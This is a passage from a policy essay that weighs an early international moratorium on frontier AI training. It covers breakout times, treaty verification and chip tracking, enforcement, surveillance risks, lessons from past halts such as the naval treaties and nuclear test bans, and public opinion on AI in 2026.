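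Inspectors have less time to detect a violation as the agreement goes on, and in Gan's main example inspections are no longer worth their cost to the two countries after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Inspectors have even less time when the rivals have equal computing power, because a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

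Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. In the model, overtaking the frozen leader is also decisive, although the leader still reaches the most advanced level first in the simulation. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, the later someone breaks the rules, the faster they can move, even if everyone has obeyed until then.

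Better chips and algorithms also help a small hidden site. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP to train with the methods of 2027, and that somebody hides 1,000 H100s, a number Scher and colleagues aren't sure inspectors could find. At the chip speed they assume, the training run would take 317 years. If the owners can replace the chips with newer ones for the same money, the time falls as follows:

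| Years into the freeze | Chips improve 35% a year, algorithms 1.3-fold | Chips frozen, algorithms 1.3-fold | Chips frozen, algorithms 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317 years | 317 years | 317 years |
| 5 | 19 years | 85 years | 16 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 23 years | 2 days |

The two-day figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at their historical pace for a decade, which is doubtful. Even so, a hidden site that is useless in 2027 could plausibly become a serious threat by 2037, and freezing chips helps much less if research on algorithms continues.

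An early moratorium can clearly survive much slower detection of violations than a late one, because a country that broke it would be further from dangerous AI. If dangerous AI was due in 2045, a country that openly broke the agreement in 2027 would still be 18 years from it at the normal pace of progress. If it was due in 2030, the country would be three years away. Each year of freeze shortens this breakout time by the fraction of normal progress that continues. If that fraction is 0.21, as in the slower overhang calculation, a three-year breakout time falls to one year after about a decade of freeze, and an 18-year one does so after about eight decades. If half of normal progress continues, these declines take four years and 34 years. A secret project would be slower than these estimates, and one with good AI researchers might be faster.

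*AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, an essay from September 2026, proposes setting the limits by breakout time. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay suggests two to three years, partly because estimates of breakout time could easily be too optimistic. Officials would tighten the limits if a better algorithm leaked. The author thinks fully autonomous AI research is only a year or two off, so meeting the target now might mean destroying the weights of GPT-6 and other leading models.

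If the danger were due in 2045, the same rule would require no freeze until about 2042. That would avoid most of the cost of an early moratorium, but only if experts could tell that the danger was that far away.

### The odds of lasting twenty years

If an agreement has the same chance p of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t. The table shows the chance that a moratorium begun in 2027 lasts until a danger due in 2030, until one due in 2045, and for twenty years.

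| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 18 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 58% | 54% |
| 5% | 86% | 40% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 15% | 12% |

The yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 1.1% for the agreement to have an 80% chance of lasting twenty years. Nobody knows the real figure, and it wouldn't stay constant. Governments might get used to the agreement and find it easier to keep, or a shrinking breakout time might make them more nervous each year. An early collapse would do less harm if the moratorium had begun well before the danger. If the agreement failed in 2037 and the danger was due in 2045, governments would probably have years to negotiate another.

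Changes of government alone could produce a yearly risk in this range. The United States will hold five presidential elections between 2027 and 2047. If each had a 15% chance of electing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 44% chance of surviving all five, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 4%. China's leadership will probably change in that time too.

States outside the agreement add to the risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Researchers and investors could speed this up by moving there. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) asks whether the two governments would have to impose capital controls and revoke researchers' passports to prevent such moves, and notes that autocracies commonly do both.

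A secret project, or even the suspicion of one, could also end the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may someday have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith worries that even if chips are well monitored, each side may assume the other is still secretly improving its algorithms, and so do the same.

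False accusations become more dangerous as breakout time falls, because the accuser has less time to wait for proof. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An innocent government might still refuse to open a military site. The draft covers such sites, but it gives inspectors less physical access to them and relies more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues accept that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

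### How inspectors would track chips

Within 120 days of MIRI's treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility and register its chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. New chips would be monitored from the factory until installation. This monitoring looks fairly manageable, since Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make nearly all the main processors. The treaty's council could also limit yearly chip production to keep breakout time from shrinking.

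Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training currently moves far more data between them than inference does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

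Scher says research on these methods is at an early stage, and that better techniques for training across scattered sites could defeat the limits on connections. A long moratorium would give engineers time to improve the methods. Scher and colleagues think ideal security features for chips might take two to five years to develop, so a moratorium that began well before the danger could have them ready in time.

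If a country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, the accused country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The 24-hour deadline is fast enough if breakout takes years, provided neither superpower vetoes the inspection.

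### Withdrawal and enforcement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent. START had a term of 15 years and let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. MIRI's draft uses nearly the same wording for withdrawal, but it has no fixed term and requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, or destroy them under supervision.

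A superpower that decided the treaty threatened its supreme interests would probably not give up the chips that made leaving worthwhile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to build, and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions as a result. They suggest that governments could add stronger measures, such as kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

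The drafters also considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A rule-breaker might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but no one could use existing models. The drafters kept the chips because they think monitoring can work.

The treaty sets out escalating responses to violations. Governments would normally begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, governments could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Countries that had never joined would be subject to the same measures.

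This might work against a small country. But the council acts by consensus, so it couldn't formally find the United States or China in violation without that country's vote. Either could still attack the other's data centres on its own, but that would risk a war between nuclear powers.

They could also respond by racing, but that threat isn't always believable. Gan tested the agreement with the much higher risks of an AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume doesn't deter the other country at first. After about six months, safety research done during the pause lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable.

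An early moratorium is hard to enforce because violations may not seem dangerous. The treaty presumes that anyone who trains an unauthorised model above the limit is trying to build superintelligence. In 2030, such a model could be no more capable than models people had already used safely for years. Few presidents would bomb a data centre over it, and if governments let small violations pass for a decade, they may struggle to convince anyone that they would use force later.

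### How enforcement reaches smaller computers

If the limit on unmonitored clusters is lowered to offset better algorithms, inspectors have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a city and shows up on satellite images. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 16 uses no more power than a row of houses. To find it, inspectors would need sales records, informants and the right to enter private buildings.

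Cheaper chips make enforcement harder still. Even if algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 1.2 after ten years. If chip design had been frozen, that much computing power would cost about $36,000 at 2025 prices, and few households would own it. If chips kept getting 35% more powerful for the same price each year, it would cost about $1,800, the price of a good gaming computer. Whether enforcement reaches people's homes therefore depends heavily on whether the ban on chip research works.

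### Surveillance and concentrated power

Belrose warned in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to permanent global tyranny. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but his main worry about them is the concentration of power.

He isn't very concerned about ordinary domestic regulation, because a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building aircraft. Rival countries, however, have no neutral body that both would trust with their most sensitive AI secrets. A single joint project, or one country strong enough to impose its decisions, could therefore end up deciding who may build advanced AI, and might also control the most powerful systems.

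Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that continuing without an agreement is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

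This reply is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is due in 2045, the treaty would prevent a concentration of power that is eighteen years away, but officials would start building the monitoring system in 2027. They might use it lightly at first, but a later government would inherit the registers and inspection powers and could use them for purposes the treaty's drafters never intended. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless legislators renew them. Sunset clauses would make abuse less likely, but each renewal would give opponents another chance to end the freeze.

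## How long moratoria on other technologies lasted and ended

Governments and scientists have halted other technologies for anywhere from seven months to half a century. Some of these halts collapsed when one country withdrew or resumed the activity without warning. In other cases, the people who had asked for a pause ended it, or a president reversed it. A few are still in force, one of them decades after its founders had promised to review it.

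### The battleship holiday, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new fleets of battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy, agreeing to abandon their building programmes for "capital ships", meaning battleships and battlecruisers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). They could build new ones only to replace old ones, and none could exceed 35,000 tons. The three largest navies gave up almost 1.8 million tons of ships between them, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

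The halt was much easier to agree on because it saved its members money. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the halt mostly confirmed cuts that governments already wanted. Britain had been planning its budgets since 1919 on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister had concluded that his country couldn't afford the fleet it had planned, and was looking for a chance to scrap it.

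Navies shifted their competition to other ships. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons but didn't limit their number, so navies built cruisers of almost exactly that size. Japan led in designing them and intended them as substitutes for the battleships it couldn't have. The treaty also let each country convert two unwanted hulls into aircraft carriers. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute credits treaty limits and tight budgets with pushing American admirals to rethink carriers and submarines, which helped them win the Pacific war.

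There was some cheating on the size of ships, which rival navies could easily count but couldn't weigh. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons and later misreported the size of its battleships.

A second treaty extended the holiday in 1930. Japan's prime minister forced it through over his admirals' objections, and a gunman shot him weeks later. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, nearly 15 years after the signing of the first treaty. By then the economic case for the limits had reversed. In the 1920s, politicians thought cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, spending on warships seemed to revive growth. A naval race followed, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the old size limit.

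Historians disagree about how much harm the naval holiday did. Costlow thinks it encouraged Britain and the United States to rearm too slowly, which gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before the American fleet outgrew its own. After the war, many Japanese concluded that the limits had served their country well, and that Japan might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals.

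### Two halts to nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Radioactive fallout gave people a concrete reason to want one. In 1959, it was found in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Nobody could check for underground tests, because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspectors. President Kennedy's advisers suspected that the Soviets were testing in secret and urged him to resume testing. In July 1961 a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured testing by two to one. According to Project Syndicate's *nuclear lessons unlearned*, weapons laboratories on both sides had been pushing to resume from the start.

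During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran experiments that released little or no nuclear energy and found safety problems in several existing weapons. They couldn't make some of the repairs until full testing resumed, according to the laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments*, so the moratorium left some weapons less safe for longer.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union started again. The United States followed underground within weeks and in the atmosphere the next April. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, has counted the tests:

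| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| All countries | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

The Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests in the sixteen months after it resumed testing, compared with 83 in all the years before the moratorium. A programme that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet laboratories must have been getting ready during the halt. Governments had also rushed to test in 1958, partly because they expected to have to stop.

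It is less clear whether the burst of testing made up for the tests missed during the moratorium. The world carried out 252 nuclear tests from 1959 to 1962. It would have carried out 220 over those four years at the 1957 rate, or 464 at the 1958 rate.

The ban that followed in 1963 covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Once negotiators left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspectors on Soviet soil, and they finished the treaty in 12 days. Testing moved underground and continued for another three decades.

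The second halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, the year the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has 188 signatures but isn't in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, haven't ratified it. The larger powers didn't resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, or after any of North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

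The second halt has held probably in part because the larger powers no longer needed to test much. They had already carried out most of the world's roughly 2,000 test explosions, and they replaced further tests with computer simulations and small experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

The major powers' thirty-year halt in nuclear testing may not hold much longer. In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States also accuses China of a very small test in June 2020, and that dispute could end the halt. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that data from the international monitoring network are inconclusive, and the network can't send inspectors because the treaty isn't in force.

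### A whaling pause with a review date

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted to reduce commercial quotas to zero from 1986. Whalers had driven several species close to extinction. The commission promised to assess whale numbers and reconsider the limit by 1990.

The International Whaling Commission never restored the quotas. By the early 1990s its scientists had developed a cautious method for setting safe catches. The chair of its scientific committee resigned in frustration in 1993, and in 1994 the commission accepted the method but didn't put it into use. By then many members opposed whaling on principle, regardless of how many whales there were.

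The International Whaling Commission cannot bind a member that formally objects. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan kept whaling under an exemption for scientific research and sold the meat, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme didn't qualify. Japan then started a smaller programme, and left the commission in 2019. Whaling by indigenous communities was legal throughout.

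Whaling did not surge after Japan left the moratorium. Japan gave up Antarctic whaling and set a quota of about 380 whales in its own waters for 2020, fewer than the roughly 600 a year it had planned to catch under its last research plans. The market for whale meat had mostly disappeared while the moratorium was in force. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, but only a few thousand in 2019.

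### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or for antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Seven months later about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

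Progress was fast after the pause. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and it reached patients in 1982. But the technique was only a year old when the pause began, so rapid progress was likely anyway. Competition soon gave researchers a reason to bypass the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet approved.

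The second pause covered gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. The US government stopped funding it in October 2014, after a summer of safety lapses in federal laboratories. Work without federal money and work abroad could continue. The pause initially stopped about twenty projects, but the NIH soon let around half of them resume. Scientists and politicians still argue about whether US-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell within the definition.

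The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review proposals. By early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects, so there was no surge. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind.

### Supersonic flight over land

Aircraft flying faster than sound produce a loud boom along their whole route. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to about eight booms a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. In 1973 the government banned supersonic flight over land for civil aircraft but not for military jets. Airliners could still fly supersonic over the ocean.

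The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land had been in place for 52 years when President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal it and set a noise standard. Engineers had eventually found ways to fly faster than sound without the boom reaching the ground, but the ban limited speed rather than noise, so it still applied to quieter aircraft.

Development had restarted before then. Boom Supersonic was founded in 2014 and flew a small test jet past the speed of sound in January 2025. It hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade, so any burst of development will be slow.

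### Human cloning and edited embryos

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries have since banned cloning people. The United States has no federal law against cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Researchers have continued to clone animals, including monkeys in 2018, and have found other ways to make stem cells that once seemed to require cloned human embryos.

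Scientists have had less success in preventing heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit. An international summit called it irresponsible in 2015. Three years later the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. The outside world had not known about the pregnancy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

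Scientists called for a formal moratorium on gene editing that children would inherit. Editing the cells of existing patients, whose children don't inherit the changes, continued and led to a treatment for sickle cell disease that was approved in 2023. By 2025 at least one American company had raised money for research on editing embryos.

### What the lasting halts have in common

| Halt | Economic value forgone | Ease of detection | Related work that continued | Harm visible at the time |
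|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 | None, it saved money | Easy to count, hard to weigh | Cruisers, carriers, submarines | Partly |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Almost none | Hard underground | Weapon design | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, since 1996 | Almost none | Easy unless very small | Simulation | Yes |
| Whaling, since 1986 | Small | Fairly easy | "Research" hunts | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little in seven months | Hard | Other genetics | No |
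| Gain of function, 2014–17 | Little | Easy only for funded work | Research abroad | No outbreak |
| Supersonic flight, 1973–2025 | Uncertain | Very easy | Subsonic jets | Yes |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Small so far | Hard | Animal cloning, gene therapy | No |

None of these halts slowed yearly growth by anything close to the 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points that an early AI moratorium probably would. The longest halts covered things that few people badly wanted to buy. Supersonic flight could be an exception, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, and they burned a great deal of fuel per passenger. The American ban had shrunk Concorde's market, though, so its poor sales don't prove that the ban did little economic harm.

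Easy detection seems to help a moratorium last, but it isn't essential. Bans on cloning seem to have held even though cloning leaves no trace like a sonic boom, which anyone under the flight path can hear. Violations can also be hidden when they involve large equipment. Before the whaling moratorium, the Soviet Union concealed catches of about 180,000 whales by its factory ships over several decades. For AI, Scher and colleagues would combine declarations with inspections, satellite images and intelligence, which is much more than the whaling commission had. But AI development gets easier to hide as chips and algorithms improve. By contrast, the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban now works better than the treaty's negotiators expected.

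In every case people could continue with something closely related, which probably made the halts easier to bear. An AI freeze would leave existing models in use, but it would also have to restrict research on algorithms, the work developers would most naturally turn to. A comparable naval treaty would also have stopped engineers from designing better cruisers.

The two biology pauses were the shortest, apart from the first halt to nuclear testing. Both pauses guarded against accidents that hadn't happened, and the researchers were eager to resume. The cloning bans have lasted decades without a visible disaster, but many people object to cloning on moral grounds, and few want it. Like the biology pauses, an early AI moratorium would guard mainly against a harm that was still hypothetical, but it would need to last as long as the whaling ban.

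Three of the halts restrained military competition between rival powers, which makes them the closest precedents for a treaty between the United States and China. Counting the current test moratorium from 1996, they have lasted about 48 years in total and collapsed twice, which is a failure rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, a twenty-year agreement would have a little over a 40% chance of surviving. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this rate is close to the 3–5% rates considered earlier, and there is no evidence in the record that 1% would be normal.

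Clear bursts followed only two of the endings, the Soviet resumption of 1961 and Japan's departure from the naval treaties. In both cases, rivals had kept their designers and factories, and one of them ended the halt on its own. No obvious burst followed when halts ended by consent or the market had shrunk, although the rapid growth of genetic engineering after 1975 is ambiguous. This fits AI Impacts' wider search, which found no good examples of overhang, and the earlier conclusion that a jump in AI is most likely if the agreement collapses.

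### What one region's ban can show

In a 2026 Overcoming Bias post, *this time is always different*, Robin Hanson argues that nearly every big change of the past few centuries was unprecedented in some way, and that opponents could always describe how it might lead to enormous losses. They often blocked a change in one large region for a time, and he says those regions did badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad before he would support blocking it. The usual reasons, such as its speed or its effect on jobs, don't persuade him. He also regards AIs as humanity's descendants, and expects them to differ from people and win conflicts with them, so some of the outcomes a moratorium is meant to prevent trouble him less than they trouble most people.

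The post doesn't name the blocked changes. When a reader asked, Hanson gave nuclear energy as the classic example. Another reader objected that this doesn't look like a ban, since the United States has 94 operating reactors and France has 57. Hanson replied that the potential was vastly larger. That may be true, but the cost is hard to measure because it depends on how cheap reactors would have become.

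A different commenter pointed out that the record is biased, because opponents of a change usually win when they are right, and the change never happens. People then see many changes that turned out well despite opposition, and few of the disasters that opposition prevented. Hanson's regional comparisons partly avoid this bias because they compare places that blocked a change with places that didn't. To avoid it fully, he would have to count both the bans that went well and those that went badly.

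Hanson's regional evidence also applies poorly to a global pause because, as a third reader objected, there would be no outside region for comparison. When the United States banned supersonic flight over land, the Soviet Union flew passengers between Moscow and Almaty on its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, but stopped after 55 passenger flights. Americans could see that they were missing very little, at least with the aircraft of the 1970s. Nobody can make the same comparison for a worldwide ban on human cloning.

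When a halt covers every region, its benefits are also hard to see. If one country allowed a banned technology and suffered for it, everyone else would learn that the ban was worthwhile. With AI this experiment might be too dangerous, since a superintelligence built in one country could threaten all of them. A halt in only one country would still allow the comparison but achieve little else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

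Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias that nobody has seen a committee with the power to block a change wait until the change seems good and only then allow it. Such committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". The whaling commission fits this description closely, because it had a deadline and a scientific method for allowing catches again, and still didn't allow them. The recombinant DNA pause is a small counterexample. Scientists stopped, agreed on precautions, resumed and later relaxed the rules. They wanted to do the research and had a good idea of what would make it safe enough. Members of an AI treaty might have neither advantage, especially if a twenty-year freeze had put opponents of AI in charge of deciding when to lift it.

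### How far the comparison goes

These halts illustrate different kinds of ending, so their proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind happens. Adding the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which almost every country stopped producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would make global bans look more successful. They would look less successful if the 1972 ban on biological weapons were included, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments couldn't establish the programme's scale until scientists began to defect in 1989.

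AI has also attracted far more money than any of these technologies. In 1974 a few university laboratories were working on recombinant DNA, and hardly any companies were involved. The companies now paying for AI chips and data centres would have a strong reason to fight any halt.

AI may be more broadly useful, too. The essay *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back progress in most other technologies. That comparison is too strong for a training freeze, which would be more like banning better generators after 1880 while letting people wire up as many houses as they liked.

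## Whether an early moratorium uses up or builds political support

Governments have sometimes halted the same activity twice, as they did with nuclear testing and gain-of-function research, so one halt doesn't rule out another. An early AI moratorium could easily end before dangerous AI is close. Governments would then have to impose another in the 2040s, and the first might make them more or less willing to do so.

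### Two accounts of political support

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The first is that the pause comes too early, people conclude it was pointless, and they become less willing to pause when it would help. He also worries that a campaign could polarise opinion so badly that institutions can't pass sensible safety rules, or could push AI companies to close ranks and sideline their safety researchers. He calls these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

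One critic replied that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but probably wouldn't be in 2026, which is a reasonable answer only if the danger is close.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in mid-2026 that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again. She thinks many people put off supporting a pause because they imagine a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that they should save for later. In her view, the main obstacle is the belief that a pause is impossible, which a first pause would disprove. It would also create the machinery for pausing, which governments shouldn't be using for the first time in an emergency. She thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more politically active after seeing institutions change the course of a technology.

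One of her readers objected that practice helps only if people think the first attempt went well, and doubted that Covid had left the world better prepared for the next pandemic. Another thought a pause imposed while the immediate risk was low could backfire, and put the odds at about even that an early pause would make a later one more likely. Others said the government could very quickly order the big American labs to stop if something frightened officials, so it might not need the practice.

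Another objection was that people who want to save a pause for later are often thinking of a company's lead over its rivals. A company six months ahead can stop for six months without falling behind, but only once. That is a reason to wait if one company or country is pausing alone, but it has little bearing on a moratorium that binds everyone.

### Warnings that come to nothing

The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher.

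Other studies have found less effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter, and people had little idea what the rate was. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them within two months. They found an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated. Both studies rely on what people said they did, so the data on tornado deaths are perhaps stronger evidence.

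During an early moratorium, people might never find out whether the danger was real, whereas they usually find out within an hour whether a tornado has hit them. Nobody could confidently call the moratorium a false alarm, so its reputation would depend on which commentators people believed.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a closer comparison, because it was a single expensive precaution against a disaster that never came. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, then stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The embarrassment didn't prevent the government from vaccinating about 80 million people against a new swine flu in 2009, although that pandemic had already begun when the campaign started.

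### After the Covid restrictions

Lockdowns initially increased support for the governments that imposed them. *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that was running in 15 Western European countries as lockdowns began. People who answered just after a lockdown started were more trusting of their government and more likely to support the governing party than people who answered just before.

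Trust later fell, at least in the United States. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys, though these can't separate the effect of restrictions from everything else that happened in those years. In a more direct backlash against the restrictions, at least 30 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials by early 2023, according to a *Washington Post* analysis.

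South Korea had the opposite experience. An outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015 and exposed serious failures. The government responded with new powers to approve tests quickly and trace contacts, and used them when Covid arrived five years later. This fits Grace's account well, but South Koreans had seen MERS kill people, whereas people living under an early moratorium would have no such event to learn from.

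An AI freeze would probably face less backlash than Covid restrictions did. Lockdowns closed schools and kept people from their families, while a training freeze would let almost everyone keep using the AI they already have. A low personal burden seems to matter. Petherick and colleagues (2021) tracked behaviour in 14 countries during 2020 and found that physical distancing declined somewhat, while mask-wearing, which is much less burdensome, kept rising.

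### Laws that create defenders or opponents

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law changes the politics around it. One example is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Polls by the health research group KFF found that 33% of Americans viewed it favourably in November 2013 and 64% did by January 2025. When Republicans tried to repeal parts of it in 2017, millions of people stood to lose insurance, and the attempt failed in the Senate by one vote.

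An earlier health law, by contrast, lost support after it passed. In 1988 the House of Representatives voted 328 to 72 for the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded health insurance for older Americans. Starting in 1989, better-off retirees had to pay an extra premium of up to $800 a year, but many of the benefits would come later. They protested, and in October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal.

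The costs of an early moratorium would also start long before its main benefit. AI companies, chip makers and their investors would notice their losses immediately, even if most voters didn't, so the first few years would probably be the most dangerous for the agreement.

Governments also get little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with county votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Of these findings, this one probably applies most directly to a freeze, because a successful freeze would give voters no visible result.

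Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might defend a moratorium for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. They could help it last through the 2030s, but they would also have a reason to oppose lifting it even after researchers had made AI safe.

### When attention moves on

Public concern about a problem often rises quickly and then fades before it is solved. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972 in *Up and Down with Ecology*. People become alarmed about a problem, realise how much it would cost to fix, get discouraged or bored, and turn to something else. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named pollution among the top problems for the government rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Interest then declined, but the Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act, both from 1970, are still in place.

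Downs thought that problems which had been through this cycle kept more attention than they had before it, partly because the new institutions kept working on them. This supports Grace's view about machinery. It also suggests that a treaty's terms matter a lot. MIRI's draft stays in force unless a country leaves, so it could survive a decade of little public interest, whereas a freeze that legislators had to renew every few years might not.

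### The politics of 2026

Concern about AI is now widespread in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. About 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

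These answers don't show that Americans would support a moratorium lasting decades. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want only safety tests, and the published results don't measure what people would give up for a slowdown.

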